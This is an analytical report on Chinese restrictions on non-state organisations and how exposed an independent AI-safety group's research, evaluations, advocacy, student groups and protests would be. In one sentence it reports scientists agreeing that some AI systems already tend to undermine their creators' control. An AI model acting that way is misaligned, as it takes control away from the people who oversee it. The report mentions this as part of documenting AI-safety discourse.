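# Chinese restrictions on political activity by non-state organisations, and what they mean for an independent AI-safety organisation

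## How China governs organisations outside the state

China has roughly 870,000 registered non-profit organisations, including charities, trade associations, scientific societies, private schools and foundations. Most work openly, and some receive public money. The Party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, decides which groups may register, supervises those that do and punishes the ones it judges political. The police administer a separate law for foreign non-profits.

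Chinese law calls registered domestic groups social organisations and sorts them into associations, social service organisations and foundations. The Ministry of Civil Affairs, which registers them, counted 872,119 at the end of 2024, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸民政部：社會團體禁設地域分支機構*. Of these, 380,985 were associations, 481,333 were social service organisations and 9,801 were foundations. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) puts the total at about 878,700. Neither count includes unregistered groups, or universities and state research institutes, which Chinese law classes as public institutions.

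The same rules apply to an independent AI-safety organisation, meaning one outside both government and the AI companies that works to prevent severe harm from people misusing the most capable AI systems or losing control of them. Its staff may do technical research, such as how to make a model act as its developers intend or how to interpret its internal workings. They may run evaluations, which test how safely a model behaves and what it can do, such as break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. Many such groups also advise governments and companies on policy, and many train newcomers through courses and fellowships. Some campaign in public for stricter rules or for a halt to the most advanced development. Chinese officials would be unlikely to treat all these activities alike, even if one organisation did them all.

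### The Party's claim and the right to associate

The Communist Party claims to "lead everything", and its leaders apply the phrase to organised social life as well as to government. *Towards a Command Civil Society?* (Snape and Wang, 2023) examines Party and government documents on social organisations from 2000 to 2022. It argues that a Leninist party acts on society both through the state's laws and agencies and directly, by placing its own members and branches inside organisations, a practice called Party building.

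The constitution contains both a right to associate and the grounds for limiting it. Article 35 grants citizens freedom of speech, the press, assembly and association. Article 1 establishes the socialist system and forbids any organisation or individual to disrupt it, and since 2018 it has described the Party's leadership as the defining feature of socialism with Chinese characteristics. Article 51 forbids citizens to infringe the interests of the state, society or the collective when exercising their freedoms, and Article 54 requires them to safeguard the security, honour and interests of the motherland. The constitution does not define these interests. A group that thinks officials have interpreted them too broadly in a regulation cannot ask a court to strike it down, because the power to interpret the constitution belongs to the Standing Committee of the national legislature.

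In practice, people in China must apply for registration to exercise their freedom of association. Snape and Wang point out that a group needs registration to exist lawfully, even if it does not want tax relief or any other privilege.

### Two ministries

A domestic group has traditionally needed approval from two official bodies. It must first find a supervising unit, a government or government-approved body in its field that will sponsor it. An education group, for example, might approach the local education bureau. Only then can it apply to register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs or one of the ministry's local bureaus. Both bodies remain responsible for the group afterwards, which is why officials and scholars call the system dual management. *2025年社会组织管理重要政策解读*, a set of training slides from Sichuan province by 宋, says the supervising unit vets the group's founding, Party building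 and any foreign-related activity, and deals with risks as they arise. The civil affairs bureau registers the group, checks its charter and leaders, and investigates violations.

Sponsoring a group brings an agency responsibility and risk but very little benefit, so many agencies refuse, and many groups never found a sponsor. For decades this was less of an obstacle than the rules suggest. Some groups registered as businesses, others attached themselves to a university or a registered organisation, and a great many operated without doing either. Local officials often knew about these groups and sometimes worked with them. The political scientist Yu Keping, cited by ICNL, wrote in 2011 that such groups had much more space in practice than laws and regulations formally gave them.

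Unlike domestic non-profits, foreign ones have answered to the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, since 1 January 2017. Groups from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan count as foreign for this purpose. Foreign non-profits may work in mainland China only through a registered representative office or a temporary activity filed with the police.

### Graduated control

Officials apply these powers unevenly. In the 2000s, the scholar Kang Xiaoguang and colleagues described a "categorised control system" in which the state treats organisations according to how useful and how politically risky it thinks they are. Groups that deliver social services face the fewest restrictions. Officials closely watch groups engaged in advocacy, legal aid, labour rights or religion and, according to ICNL, have harassed or forcibly closed many of them.

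Wenzhou, a manufacturing city in Zhejiang province, is an example of generous state support. Its government concentrates support on industry associations, science and technology groups, charities and neighbourhood services. Over four years it granted 43.44 million yuan to 802 charitable projects and drew in more than 30 million yuan of private money, according to *从“量的优化”到“质的跃升” 温州社会组织四年蝶变观察* (2026), a report on the city's own news site, 温州网. Organisations with good official ratings also receive one-off awards of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. The national government favours technology groups too. A ministry official said that China had more than 24,000 of them at the end of 2023, according to Li's *Chinese NGOs aim to make bigger intl impact* (2024).

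*Ten Years After the Charity Law* (Wu, 2026) draws on interviews with 37 people from 30 grassroots groups in the Pearl River Delta, the factory region around Guangzhou, conducted between September 2021 and May 2022. Organisations that gave injured workers legal advice had largely disappeared under government pressure. The surviving groups described their clients as "migrant populations", a less sensitive term than "workers", and offered hobby clubs and cheap early childhood education. They served much the same people as before but no longer helped them press claims. Officials had objected to the kind of activity rather than its subject matter.

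### From 1998 to 2026

The present framework dates from October 1998, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued regulations for associations and for private service organisations. It added rules for foundations in 2004. Enforcement was patchy, and few of these organisations had a Party presence. In 2000 the ministry's head of non-profit management cited a survey in which 89 per cent of associations in Beijing and 91 per cent in Shanghai had no Party organisation.

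Between about 2009 and 2013 the system seemed to be loosening, as local governments experimented with letting some kinds of group register directly, without a supervising unit. In a 2018 draft regulation, the ministry proposed allowing this nationally for four categories of group, including science and technology associations. It never adopted the draft, and its June 2026 legislative agenda does not mention the draft.

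Policy changed direction in 2013, Xi Jinping's first full year as Party leader. That year the leadership circulated an internal text, later leaked, known as Document No. 9, which listed civil society among seven dangerous Western ideas. The leaked version claims that people who promote civil society want to remove the Party's leadership from grassroots self-government and eventually form a political opposition. This claim about motive helps to explain why officials can see a threat in a group that has never criticised the Party. Scholars responded by avoiding the term "civil society", which Snape and Wang found had almost disappeared from China's main academic database by 2018. Meanwhile, police detained activists and the authorities shut down well-known organisations. In 2015 the Party's Central Committee called for a Party organisation in every social organisation, and by 2017 the Party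 reported that 303,000 of them, or 61.7 per cent, had one.

Two laws followed in 2016. The Charity Law, in force from September, made it easier for registered Chinese groups to raise money at home. But the Foreign NGO Law, in force from January 2017, put foreign money and foreign partners under police scrutiny and barred unregistered groups from both.

The government then stopped tolerating unregistered groups. It calls any group that acts as a non-profit without registering as one an "illegal social organisation", and it ran three national campaigns against such groups between 2018 and 2023. In the first, according to Wu, the authorities penalised more than 14,000. In the 2021 campaign, 22 Party and state agencies went further and jointly ordered banks, venues, media, internet companies and registered organisations to stop dealing with unregistered groups, which removed the practical support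 those groups had relied on to survive.

Since 2023 the Party has centralised control over organisations outside the state. In March 2023 it created a Central Social Work Department to oversee Party building in private companies and social organisations. That December the legislature amended the Charity Law to require that charity work uphold the Party's leadership and that charities report any cooperation with foreign organisations. Under an opinion published in April 2026, Party social work departments vet candidates for the leadership of industry associations on political standards, as 聯合新聞網's *大陸出手整頓行業協會商會 加強黨領導與監管* reported. Since August 2026, associations' branches have also had to uphold the Party's overall leadership, under rules described in 세계일보's *中 사회단체도 ‘당 영도’ 명시… 당국 통제력 강화*.

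### The government's reasons and the critics' reply

The ministry justifies its enforcement first as a way to protect the public, saying that many illegal social organisations falsely suggest they have official backing. The 203 that officials banned in 2025 included a self-styled "China Low-Altitude Economy Alliance" and a "Distance Education Development Foundation", according to the state television report *打击冒用“全国”等字样命名 去年共取缔各类非法社会组织203个* (李, 2026). Officials also say they would rather bring some groups into the registration system. Of the 702 illegal organisations they dealt with in the first half of 2026, they banned 63, ordered 399 to dissolve and guided 77 toward registration, according to *上半年各级民政部门累计处置非法社会组织702个* (朱, 2026). They named the other 163 in lists of suspected illegal organisations or in notices asking for information.

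A second reason is order. Ministry officials told state media in 2023 that their campaign was necessary for "social harmony and stability", and they also say that dormant "zombie" organisations waste resources and hide risks. The third is foreign interference, as officials and state media describe foreign-funded groups as possible threats to national security. All of these reasons share a positive idea of public benefit, in which non-profits exist to supply services and help carry out national policy on matters such as rural poverty and care for the elderly.

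Critics answer that the system suppresses peaceful, harmless activity. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that reports each year on human rights there, wrote in *Civil Society* that in 2024 the authorities continued to "control, co-opt, or dismantle" independent groups. It quoted Human Rights Watch's conclusion that China has no independent civil society. Critics also call the charge of illegality partly circular, since a group may be unregistered only because no agency would sponsor it.

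The government's strongest argument is fraud, since impostors exist and a public register is an ordinary remedy for them. But the advice centres for injured workers deceived nobody, so the case for closing them has to rest on public order and political risk. The argument from foreign interference has a similar weakness. Before 2016 the law reserved public fundraising largely for organisations close to the government, which left many grassroots groups with foreign donors as their main source of money, so accepting foreign money was weak evidence of a foreign agenda.

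### Decline or a reshaped sector

Scholars disagree about the effects of this control. On one reading, the sector is shrinking. The number of registered organisations has fallen every year since 2022, by 1.11 per cent in 2024, according to 联合早报's *中国活跃社会组织数量下降 民政部出台注销指引*. Foundations recorded their first net annual decrease in 2025. In the first half of 2026, 156 foundations closed and 76 opened, Caixin's *China’s Charities Contract for First Time as Donors Turn to Universities* (2026) reported. Politics is only part of the cause. Caixin's source at the data network that tracks foundations pointed to a national enforcement campaign that began in late 2024 and to a slow economy, which had led some foundations to close voluntarily.

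Others argue that the Party is rebuilding the sector to its own design. Snape and Wang say the Party wants to eliminate unregistered groups, control who may register, and plan the work of those that do. They call this goal a "command civil society", by analogy with a command economy. Wu agrees about the direction but questions how far the Party itself has reached, because party building was largely absent from some of the groups in the Pearl River Delta, which dealt mainly with local government offices. Older work gives society a larger role. Jessica Teets argued in 2014 that non-profits can support an authoritarian state as well as threaten it, and Deng Zhenglai warned in 2011 that theories of state control underestimate the ingenuity of people who organise.

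The total number of organisations cannot settle this, because officials dealt with some 75,000 "zombie" organisations between 2021 and 2025, and removing a group that had already stopped working does society little harm. The mix of organisations is more informative. In Wenzhou the total fell from 9,348 to 7,530 in four years, while science and technology groups rose from 220 to 285 and charities from 133 to 275. These figures come from a city government reporting its own success, but they fit the interviews from the Pearl River Delta, where service work survived and rights work mostly did not. Private donors have also moved toward state-approved institutions. Caixin reported that single gifts of more than 10 million yuan to universities totalled 12.17 billion yuan in 2024, up 130 per cent in a year when donations to foundations as a whole fell by 15 per cent.

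## Judging whether planned work counts as political

Foreign non-profits in mainland China may work on the economy, education, science, culture, health, sport, the environment, and poverty and disaster relief. Article 5 of the Foreign NGO Law bars them from threatening national reunification, security or ethnic unity, harming "national and social interests", and engaging in or financing political activities. The official English text, the Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administration of Activities* (2018), defines none of these terms. Nearly ten years after the law passed, *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis, still restated the ban without a definition.

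Article 5 forbids foreign groups to engage in religious activities "illegally", which implies that some religious activity is lawful. Its ban on political activity has no such qualifier, so foreign groups have no permitted kind of political work to apply for.

Under Article 47, the authorities can suspend a foreign group's registration or stop its temporary activities, and the police can detain the people directly responsible for up to 15 days even if nobody has committed a crime. The ministry can also put the group on an "unwelcome list", which bars it from opening an office or running activities in the mainland again. Article 47 also punishes inciting resistance to the law, spreading rumours and publishing "harmful information" that damages national security or national interests, so a research report could breach it without being political.

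A Chinese group that takes only Chinese money falls outside Article 5. It must still comply with the Charity Law, which forbids charitable work that endangers national security or harms the public interest. ICNL also reports broad informal prohibitions on advocacy, labour, gender and sexuality, religion and ethnic minority affairs. Article 53 lets foreign schools, scientific institutes and academic organisations cooperate with their Chinese counterparts under separate rules, but the ban in Article 5 still applies to them, and a breach can lead to criminal liability.

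### Official and legal readings

Officials have explained the ban mostly by describing the groups they want to stop. Hao Yunhong, who ran the police ministry's office for foreign non-profits, said that a "minority" of these groups could harm national security (quoted in Mirasola, *Understanding China's Foreign NGO Activities Law*, 2016). Hua Chunying, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, promised to hold to account groups that "attempt to subvert China's political power" (reported in Tibetan Review, *China cites NED to justify tightened rein on foreign NGOs*, 2016).

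Zhu Jidong, a researcher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in Beijing Review's *An Interpretation of China's Overseas NGO Management Law* that some foreign groups had engaged in political activities "unrelated to their main activities". Others, he wrote, had worked with anti-communist elements to promote a "color revolution", the official term for a popular uprising that topples a government with foreign encouragement. The first complaint suggests that a planner could check whether each activity follows from the group's registered purpose. A scientific society that starts collecting signatures would fail this test, whatever the petition is about. However, Zhu's article has no legal force, and staying within a registered purpose would not protect work that officials disliked for other reasons.

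At a press conference on the day China's foreign NGO law passed, the legislative official Guo Linmao said that "beneficial" cooperation, in fields such as education, health and the natural sciences, would be exempt. The campaign group Human Rights in China replied in *China's New FNGO Law Seeks to Divide and Conquer China's Civil Society* (2016) that nobody knew what "exempt" meant. Its director, Sharon Hom, warned that the distinction between welcome and unwelcome groups could shift at any time.

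Lawyers have tried to define the restrictions more precisely. *China's Overseas NGO Law* (Deng, 2017) lists the promotion of human rights, democracy and labour rights as the sensitive work the law mainly targets. Mirasola looked for the missing definitions in the Criminal Law. It ties national unity to separatism, and national security to offences such as treason, armed rebellion and subversion. If "public interest" also covers public order, the ban extends to "picking quarrels", an offence defined so loosely that it could cover almost any public dispute. In China Development Brief's *Lawyers' Tips for INGOs*, two Chinese non-profit lawyers said that legality depends on an activity's content rather than its scale, so keeping a seminar small would not make it lawful.

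*The Foreign NGOs Management Law*, a 2016 commentary in *Made in China Journal*, raises the more basic objection that work in the permitted fields is itself political at some level, because anyone who tries to reduce poverty or pollution has a view about what the government should do. Read literally, the ban on political activity would cover much of what the law invites foreign groups to do.

The registration records show roughly how officials have decided this. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, sorted the activities and offices listed on the police ministry's website by subject and found some under human rights, labour, LGBTQ issues and religion. But *Enforcing Boundaries* (Ye and Heiss, 2024), a draft study of all 593 representative offices registered between 2017 and 2021, found none that did human rights advocacy. Just over half belonged to trade bodies and industry associations.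 Some groups have therefore been able to work in China on sensitive subjects, but advocacy on those subjects seems to have kept groups from opening a permanent office. The records omit groups that never applied or gave up, so they cannot show how many tried.

### How an undefined ban restrains people

As of early 2019, ChinaFile knew of no temporary activity that the police had publicly rejected because of its content. Proposals stalled before reaching the police, when a group could not find a Chinese partner or the partner's own supervisors would not approve the plan. Like the sponsors of domestic groups, these bodies carry the risk and gain little, so their staff have reason to apply a stricter standard than the police might.

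The police rarely refuse anything in public, so they rarely have to give reasons, and foreign groups have no published decisions to show them what counts as political. In *China* (2016), which called for the law's repeal, the advocacy network Chinese Human Rights Defenders objected that the police could halt an activity on national security grounds with no apparent way to challenge them. The ministry has since said that foreign groups may appeal under ordinary administrative law, according to ChinaFile, which knew of nobody who had tried.

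Sponsors also bargain over the content of a group's work before it registers. Ye and Heiss report that Oxfam obtained its office in 2017 only after negotiations with its proposed sponsor forced it to stop collaborating with other organisations and local agencies. They compare such laws to a weapon that hangs on the wall and never fires. Warnings may also be informal. *The Foreign NGOs Management Law* cites a labour activist in Shenzhen who said that state security officers had invited him to "have a tea" in 2015 and warned him that the police, who would soon be in charge, were "rather savage".

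Zhu defends China's rules by arguing that regulating foreign groups is ordinary practice, and cites Russia and India. Many democracies restrict charities' political work too. The Charity Commission for England and Wales, for example, forbids charities to support political parties but publishes guidance that allows them to campaign for a change in the law. Chinese law has no equivalent guidance. Mirasola argues that some ambiguity is likely to persist because it gives the state the most room to act.

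### Cases on both sides of the line

The Beijing Yirenping Centre fought discrimination against people with hepatitis B, HIV and disabilities. It brought lawsuits, wrote to ministries, sought press coverage and campaigned for the government's 2010 ban on hepatitis B tests for job applicants. In March 2015 police detained five feminists who had planned to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport. Some of them had worked with Yirenping. Later that month police searched the centre's Beijing office and took away computers. Foreign Ministry spokesman Hong Lei told reporters that the centre was suspected of breaking the law and would be punished, but did not name the offence. That summer police detained two former employees on suspicion of "illegal business operations", though no official publicly called the centre's anti-discrimination work illegal.

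The economist Mao Yushi and four colleagues founded the Unirule Institute of Economics in Beijing in 1993. It argued for free markets and against the privileges of state-owned companies, and its scholars also criticised the country's leaders. Mao published a scathing essay on Mao Zedong in 2011, and in 2018 the law professor Xu Zhangrun used Unirule's website to attack the abolition of presidential term limits. Officials had already closed the institute's main website and social media accounts in January 2017, citing licensing rules. In July 2018 its landlord locked staff out of their office, and in August 2019 a district civil affairs bureau declared Unirule an unregistered organisation, and it shut down. The official grounds were administrative, although border officers cited national security when they stopped its director from flying to a conference at Harvard in 2018.

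In the summer of 2018 workers at Jasic Technology, a maker of welding equipment in Shenzhen, tried to form a trade union. The company dismissed several of them, and police detained those who protested. Students and recent graduates from leading universities, many of them members of campus Marxist societies, travelled there to support the workers and posted open letters online. In late August police raided the flat where they were staying and detained about 50 people, and they detained more that autumn. The state news agency Xinhua blamed a foreign-funded labour centre for stirring up the dispute. The students' statements quoted Marx and Mao and professed loyalty to the Party.

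The Beijing LGBT Center, which opened in 2008, offered counselling, ran social events, trained therapists and worked with academic partners to survey sexual minorities. In May 2023 it announced that it was closing that day because of "force majeure", a legal term for events beyond one's control. Officials made no public accusation against it.

Environmental groups gained new powers while these organisations lost ground. A draft of the revised environmental law would have let only a few organisations sue polluters in the public interest. The final version, in force since 2015, extended that right to environmental non-profits registered with civil affairs authorities at city level or above, and the Supreme People's Court confirmed that reading, according to ICNL. Groups also needed five years of work in the field and a clean legal record. In 2015, two of them, Friends of Nature and Fujian Green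 Home, won a landmark judgment against the operators of an illegal quarry.

### Topic, mobilisation, foreign ties or criticism

The closure of the Beijing LGBT Center is the strongest evidence for the idea that officials object to certain topics. The centre mainly provided services, was not known for attacking the Party, and worked on a subject that ICNL lists as informally off limits. But it also brought a community together under an independent organisation, and officials gave no reason for the closure, so more than one explanation is possible.

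An organisation's topic does not always fully explain how the authorities treat it. Ye and Heiss compare two foreign environmental groups with long records in China. The Nature Conservancy, which describes its approach as "non-confrontational" and works closely with governments, obtained a representative office in May 2017 with permission to work in 27 provinces. Greenpeace, which uses peaceful protest to expose polluters, never obtained one and instead filed 67 temporary activities over the five years of the study. It kept working with Chinese partners, so its confrontational style seems to have prevented it from getting a representative office without shutting it out of China entirely.

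The case of the Jasic students suggests that mobilising people can make work political even when the Party officially endorses the cause. The students supported trade unions and used Marxist language, both of which the Party endorses, but they also organised across universities, travelled to another city to join a dispute and called on the public for support. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts similarly found that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could prompt collective action, even when those posts supported the government. Their study predates most of the tightening under Xi Jinping.

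Unirule is the main counterexample, since it published papers and held seminars but never called for street protests. Its closure suggests that sustained public criticism of the leadership by a well-known organisation with a following can be enough to get it closed. Some of the pressure on Unirule came before Xu's essay, so the essay cannot be the whole reason.

Foreign ties alone explain the least about what counts as political. Ye and Heiss's list of registered groups includes the Ford Foundation and the Gates Foundation, and the Jasic students were citizens acting on a domestic grievance. Foreign money matters more as an aggravating factor, because it makes Article 5 relevant and gives officials an easy way to explain a group's motives, as in Xinhua's account of the Jasic dispute.

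Most of these cases fit a pattern of organised pressure through channels that the Party-state has not opened. Yirenping and the environmental groups both used the courts, but the environmental groups did so under a law that provided for such lawsuits. The Beijing LGBT Center fits the pattern least well. These are also famous closures, chosen because they ended badly, so they don't show how often such work passes without trouble.

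### AI-safety work, from least to most exposed

The ranking below is an inference from the law and the cases above. It assumes a small domestic group without foreign funding. Foreign money makes every activity riskier, and Article 5 bars using it for any activity that officials consider political.

| Activity | Likely exposure | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | Low | A public campaign built on the results |
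| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Low to moderate | Publishing poor results for a named Chinese company |
| Policy papers | Low to moderate when officials ask for them | Public criticism of a ministry or the Party |
| Open letters | Moderate | Demands on Chinese leaders, or mass signatures |
| Evaluations on censored subjects | Low inside a company, high in public | Publishing the prompts and answers |
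| Calls to pause development | Moderate to high | Naming Chinese projects, or foreign backing |
| Independent student groups | High | Links between campuses |
| Support for whistleblowers | High | Holding documents from companies or the state |
| Protests | Very high | Any attempt to proceed without approval |

Officials have shown no objection to technical safety research. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and an alignment laboratory at Peking University publish such work, and that an official 2025 framework acknowledges the risk of losing control of AI. Both institutions have state backing, but it is reasonable to infer that an independent group doing the same research would be equally welcome as long as it confined itself to research.

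Evaluations are harder to classify because the same test can be a legal duty or an offence. Chinese rules that took effect in 2023 require security assessments of public generative AI services, and a technical standard issued the following year directs companies to test their models on banks of questions, including at least 500 that a model should refuse to answer. Companies therefore routinely test politically sensitive prompts. An outside group that published a comparison of how Chinese models answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen killings would be running a similar test, but publishing the results would spread the censored material and expose the censorship. Article 47's ban on "harmful information" could cover that if the group were foreign.

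Tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen or break into a network do not need such questions, but the restriction does affect research on honesty. Models trained to avoid certain facts are natural subjects for studying whether AI systems withhold what they know, and a group in the mainland would probably have to leave them out.

Unirule was closed, but non-state groups can shape legislation on at least some subjects. ICNL credits civil society groups with pushing for the Anti-Domestic Violence Law of 2016 and contributing to it. ICNL also warns that officials may treat policy advocacy as outside an organisation's approved activities, so the wording of its charter matters. Proposing testing standards to a ministry in a policy paper seems much safer than publishing a paper on why the ministry has failed.

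Chinese authorities have punished one open letter severely and apparently tolerated another. In 2009 a court sentenced the writer Liu Xiaobo to 11 years in prison for inciting subversion, largely over Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. In May 2023 prominent Chinese scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading Chinese AI scientists also took part in a 2025 dialogue in Shanghai, whose participants agreed, according to 80,000 Hours, that some AI systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' control. The scientists in both cases were eminent and were making a scientific judgement, and the 2023 statement asked nothing specific of Beijing. It is unknown whether officials would tolerate the same words from several thousand students.

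A call to pause AI development would conflict with the government's goal of national leadership in AI. Many people in China also see American technology controls as an attempt to hold the country back, and a foreign-funded group that asked only Chinese companies to stop would look to them like part of that attempt. A proposal for a verified pause by every country would be easier to defend, and a Chinese scientist could probably discuss it at a conference. Campaigning for it would be riskier, because an organisation would then be mobilising people as well as disagreeing with national policy.

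Student groups resemble the Jasic case, in which officials saw campus study groups turn into a network of activists. Universities also control which student societies may exist. A reading group hosted by a computer science department and supervised by a professor has little in common with those study groups, but a chain of independent chapters that share materials, leaders and a cause is much closer to them, even if its members only discuss papers.

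Police may act against a whistleblower even when the warning is accurate, technical and private. In January 2020 police in Wuhan made the doctor Li Wenliang sign a reprimand for spreading false statements after he warned colleagues in a private chat group about a new SARS-like illness. Li died of Covid-19 the next month. After public outrage, central government investigators found the reprimand improper and the police withdrew it. An organisation that collected warnings from whistleblowers at AI companies would also hold confidential documents, and Article 47 punishes foreign groups that illegally obtain state secrets.

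The rules on protest are the most explicit. Organisers must apply to the police five days in advance, and the Assembly Law forbids spontaneous gatherings. Residents of one city may not organise or join a demonstration in another, foreigners need approval to join one organised by Chinese citizens, and police can detain the organisers of an unapproved assembly for up to 15 days. ICNL reports that many groups never apply, because they expect a refusal and fear that applying would attract attention. In 2012 a gay rights group did lead hundreds of people on an AIDS walk along the Great Wall without a formal application, but its partner was a government-run foundation. A small protest outside a Chinese AI company, of the kind that campaigners hold in London or San Francisco, would not have the protection of such a partner.

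### Membership, belief and the effective altruism label

Some AI-safety organisations face an additional legal problem because they belong to a movement. Article 28 of the Foreign NGO Law forbids foreign groups from recruiting members in mainland China unless the State Council makes an exception. The police can warn a group that breaches this rule or order it to stop and, in serious cases, suspend its registration. Article 18 forbids foreign groups from setting up branches.

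Neither article defines its terms. Deng reads "recruit members" as something more than passing on information about membership, and notes that the law does not stop Chinese citizens from joining a foreign organisation. In 2017 she advised avoiding open recruitment until the ministry clarified the rule. She also noted that a "branch" might mean anything from a registered entity to a casual group. A professional society can adapt by selling subscriptions to its journal. Adapting is harder for a movement, because its local chapters, introductory fellowships and alumni networks exist largely to bring people in. Whether a fellowship counts as recruitment is untested, but one that ends with an invitation to join a community looks much more like recruitment than a course that ends with an exam.

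Teaching is sensitive even when it doesn't involve membership. Ye and Heiss expected education to be uncontentious, yet their model predicts that a foreign education group will receive permission to work in 6 to 15 provinces, compared with 25 to 31 for an arts group. They connect this to an old official fear that foreign organisations will spread Western ideas. The number of provinces is a rough measure of sensitivity, since some education charities may want to work in only a few. But a foreign-run course that teaches young people how to think about humanity's future is closer to what officials fear than a statistics course is.

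Officials have also suppressed spiritual and religious groups. In 1999 a peaceful vigil by the spiritual movement Falun Gong near the leadership's compound in Beijing set off a national crackdown. In December 2012 police detained roughly 1,000 members of a Christian sect, the Church of Almighty God, for spreading predictions that the world was about to end. No official is known to have compared AI-safety groups with either movement, and scientists who discuss extinction in engineering terms are in a very different position. An AI-safety group would resemble these movements more if it combined talk of catastrophe with a private vocabulary, large personal donations and campus recruitment.

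Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, has trained and funded many people in AI safety. Critics call it dogmatic, and its image suffered when one of its largest donors, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was exposed as a fraud. *AI Safety in China*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer familiar with China, called effective altruism "a toxic brand" there and blamed the idea of altruism itself. The post estimated that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates from the movement. It advised the field to cut ties with the movement and pay good researchers well, and said Chinese researchers found it repugnant when employers demanded a promise never to work on AI capabilities.

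Several readers offered explanations. One said that most Chinese families remember being duped by people who proclaimed their own moral superiority, and thought the public would have nothing against altruists who claimed no status. Another objected to the movement's conduct more than its ideals, and saw "cultist egoism" in its debates over whether publishing safety research was good. Others disagreed with the post. One attributed the lack of safety work almost entirely to the language barrier, and expected Chinese audiences to be about as receptive as Western ones once someone presented the arguments competently. These are personal impressions from a self-selected forum, and they concern reputation rather than law. The post's writer thought the government would most likely not respond at all to a well-funded safety project.

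The post's picture of the field is now out of date. Chinese laboratories publish safety research, the state has written loss of control into official guidance, and 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, lists several Chinese companies that have done at least some safety work. This growth happened mostly inside universities, companies and state-backed institutes. It supports the writer's view that Chinese researchers would take up AI safety once it offered a career, and it is evidence that AI safety can spread without the effective altruism name. It does not show whether the name does harm, because few of these institutions ever used it.

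A group may lawfully leave the label out of its publicity, but a foreign non-profit that registers an office must give the police evidence of where its money comes from. The Chinese partner that files a temporary activity must do the same. An official who looks up a funder will find what the funder has published about its beliefs.

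## Registering a Chinese organisation

Founders in mainland China can register one of the three kinds of social organisation, set up a company, or persuade a university or other public institution to create a centre for them. In the table, "civil affairs" means the Ministry of Civil Affairs or one of its local bureaus.

| Form | Who approves it | What it needs | What it may do | Who can close it |
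|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Supervising unit, then civil affairs | 50 individual or 30 institutional members, premises, qualified staff, 30,000 to 100,000 yuan | Serve its members within an approved charter | Civil affairs |
| Social service organisation | Supervising unit, then civil affairs | Premises, staff, capital that varies by city and field | Provide services such as research or training | Civil affairs |
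| Foundation | Supervising unit, then civil affairs | At least 2 million yuan | Spend donated money on public benefit projects | Civil affairs |
| Company | Market regulator | An address, at least one shareholder, declared capital | Sell services within its registered business scope | Its owners or the market regulator |
| University centre | The university | A host that will answer for it | Research and teach in the university's name | The university |

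### The three non-profit forms

An association is a membership body for Chinese citizens, though companies and other organisations outside government may also join. Under the State Council's *Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations (Revised in 2016)* (2016), it may not run a business for profit. It must have at least 50 individual members, 30 institutional members, or 50 members in all if it mixes the two. According to ICNL, it also needs a fixed location, suitably qualified staff, and assets of 100,000 yuan for a national association or 30,000 yuan for a local one. The State Council's *Regulations for Registration and Management of Social Associations* (1998) also required full-time staff, so volunteers alone would not be enough.

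The State Council revised these rules in March 2026, making associations easier to wind up. Lexis China's *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026) describes changes to the rules on merging and ending industry associations, appointing liquidators through the courts, and deregistering organisations that cannot deregister themselves. Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations on registration administration* (2026) covers the same changes. Neither mentions a change to the minimum requirements for members, assets, premises or staff, so these very probably still apply.

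Officials can also refuse to register an association because another one in the same area already does similar work. This could be a problem for anyone founding an AI association, because China has had a national learned society for AI, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, since 1981, and several provinces have their own.

A social service organisation has no members, so a small team can run it through a board. Private schools, clinics and independent research institutes often take this form. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's *Notice on Matters Related to the Registration of Social Service Organizations* (2025) sets out one city's requirements. Founders must prove that they can use their premises for at least a year. If they register with the city rather than a district, they generally need at least 100,000 yuan in capital, at least two-thirds of it from non-state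 sources. The charter must devote any surplus to public benefit and forbid distributing it. Other cities set their own figures.

A foundation needs far more money. The minimum was 2 million yuan in 2018, according to *The Draft Regulation for Registration and Management of Social Organizations* (2018), a post on the researcher Shawn Shieh's blog, NGOs in China. The 2004 rules also limited staff pay and welfare to 10 per cent of a foundation's annual spending. The Charity Law has since set separate spending standards for charities, but a foundation still suits a grant-maker better than a laboratory, whose main cost is salaries.

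Any of the three can apply for charitable status, which brings some fundraising and tax advantages. Advancing science counts as a charitable purpose, so a safety institute could argue that it qualifies. But only about 15,000 organisations have the status, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, according to *Ten Years After the Charity Law*.

### Why few agencies will sponsor a group

Any government department at county level or above may act as a supervising unit for groups in its field. For example, Beijing's health commission is the supervising unit for 北京佑安爱心家园, a small Beijing association that educates people about HIV and chronic liver disease. The association's draft charter of June 2026 limits its membership and activities to Beijing and lists the work it may do, including research, training, lectures and consultancy. The charter also puts the association under the supervision of the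 civil affairs bureau, Party-building bodies and other government departments.

Sponsoring a group brings the supervising unit work and a risk of punishment, both of which an official can avoid by refusing the application. 宋's training slides list 38 supervisory duties divided among different parts of the government, nine of which fall to the supervising unit. After the initial vetting, it must check the group every year, set up a system for reporting major events, and guide the group through corrections or liquidation. *Cultivate Aridity and Deprive them of Air*, a 2021 essay in *Made in China Journal*, notes that a national notice that year threatened penalties for supervising units as well as for the groups they sponsor.

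AI safety groups may also struggle to find a sponsor because no government body is clearly responsible for the field. The science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator all deal with AI, and each could plausibly refer founders to another. A sponsor would also have to judge whether work on loss of control was science, security or politics. Founders who already know a senior academic or official in the field therefore have a large advantage. ICNL reports that sponsorship was hardest to obtain for groups without strong government connections.

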